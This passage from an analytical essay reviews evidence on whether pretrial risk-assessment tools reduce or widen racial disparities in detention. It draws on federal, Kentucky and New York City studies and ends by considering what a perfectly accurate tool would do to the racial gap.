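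That last check tests whether the ratio shifted when the PTRA was introduced, but it does not show how many Black defendants officers would have recommended for detention at the start or end of the period. Separate yearly rates for Black and white defendants would show this, and the court system's database holds the information. Until someone publishes those rates, the fall from 1.68 to 1.17 is good evidence that federal officers now treat the two groups more alike, but poor evidence that fewer Black defendants are in jail.

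### Studies across many places

Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) reviewed 21 studies of whether risk tools worsen racial or ethnic disparities. According to a summary by Lowenkamp and colleagues, the weight of the evidence was that the tools "can contribute to reductions in disparities", although the reviewers wanted more rigorous research. This is serious evidence against the prediction that the tools would make disparities worse across the board. It does not refute Green's main claim, since a tool can reduce a disparity and still leave one about as large as the difference in base rates.

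Much of this literature compares a court before and after it adopted a tool. Courts rarely change only one thing at a time, as New Jersey shows, and the same change may lower a disparity ratio while raising the number of people in jail. In a review, counting how often disparities rose or fell is safer than inferring what caused the changes.

Disparities also persist where courts have risk scores. MDRC's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pretrial Processes*, published in 2024, examined seven places. In the two where the researchers could compare people with similar risk levels and equally serious charges, Black and Hispanic people still fared worse. In one place, the researchers followed cases through sentencing and found that the differences added up from stage to stage. Differences in the charges mattered a great deal, but bond amounts and detention before trial also contributed to longer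 sentences for Black and Hispanic people facing the same charges.

Decision-makers can also interpret the same score differently for different defendants. To test this, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen had people recruited online read descriptions of real defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Participants who also saw a tool's estimate predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the tool alone. Seeing the estimate also tended to raise their view of Black defendants' risk and lower their view of white defendants' risk. In a later experiment, seeing a score led people to weigh risk more heavily when choosing whether to detain someone, which slightly widened the racial difference in their choices. The participants were not judges and their answers did not affect anyone's liberty, so the experiments show one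 way scores can be misused but provide little evidence of how often this happens in court.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied judges who received risk scores when they sentenced people for felonies. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges used their discretion to depart from the scores. The judges also appeared to rely on the scores less as the years passed. Judges have more time and information at sentencing than at bail, but these results still make it harder to assume that courts would achieve the large gains found in simulations of ideal use.

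### How judges decide without a score

These results look different when compared with the decisions judges make without a tool, or with one they may ignore. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates how much of the racial gap in release rates in New York City reflects differences in risk. The method it uses to estimate the city's base rates also makes it possible to compare Black and white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again.

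The researchers found that two-thirds of the gap remained in that comparison. The whole gap was about 7 points, so roughly 5 points separated Black and white defendants who posed the same risk. They found signs of both racial bias and *statistical discrimination*, the use of race as a clue to how risky someone is.

On these figures, a court that treated equally risky people alike would cut the racial gap from 7 points to about 2, which is probably the best reason to want a tool of some kind. But a perfect tool would raise the gap to 9 points.

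Judges often cannot tell who would be arrested again, so much of the difference in risk between Black and white defendants never shows up in whom they detain. They detain many people who would not be arrested again, release many who would, and treat the two groups somewhat unequally. A tool that predicted every outcome correctly would remove the unequal treatment and the needless detentions, but it would also identify everyone the judges had missed, and more of those people would be Black than white. Courts that followed it would also detain far more people, unless they used it only for the most serious risks.

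New York's figures therefore support both sides. Defenders of the tools can point to the 5 points that accuracy would remove, which come from judges detaining some people while releasing others just like them. Green can point out that a perfect tool would replace the whole gap with a 9-point one, which is more than the 5 points removed. Judged only by the size of the racial gap, the biased judges do better than the perfect tool, which is a good reason to look also at who is in jail and why.

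### What real tools reveal about a perfect one

Some of these studies compare a tool's scores with what defendants went on to do, and others compare judges' decisions with the tool's advice. A perfect tool would remove the errors in its scores, but it would not by itself make judges follow its advice. If judges had followed the advice, the racial gap in their decisions would have been about a third of its actual size in Kentucky and would have nearly disappeared in New York City's violent felony cases.

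Studies of imperfect tools cannot show whether a perfect one would be just, so people can disagree about that without misreading the evidence. Even if a court's tool had reduced both the ratio and the gap, Green could still object to the remaining detention, because his argument is about why the people in jail were at high risk. If disparities had grown after a court adopted a tool, as they did in Kentucky, a defender of the tools could reply that the judges had ignored the advice.

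Judges have a legitimate reason to depart from a risk score because every tool makes mistakes. A tool that never erred would remove that reason, and the uneven compliance that contributed heavily to Kentucky's racial gap might shrink. Detention rates would then reflect the full difference in base rates, because judges' departures would no longer reduce it or add to it.

Judges might also keep departing from a tool's advice however accurate it became. Those in New York City who refused to release people on gun charges were probably worried about a shooting rather than a missed court date. The city's tool predicts only whether defendants will return to court, and the law does not let judges consider the risk of a shooting.
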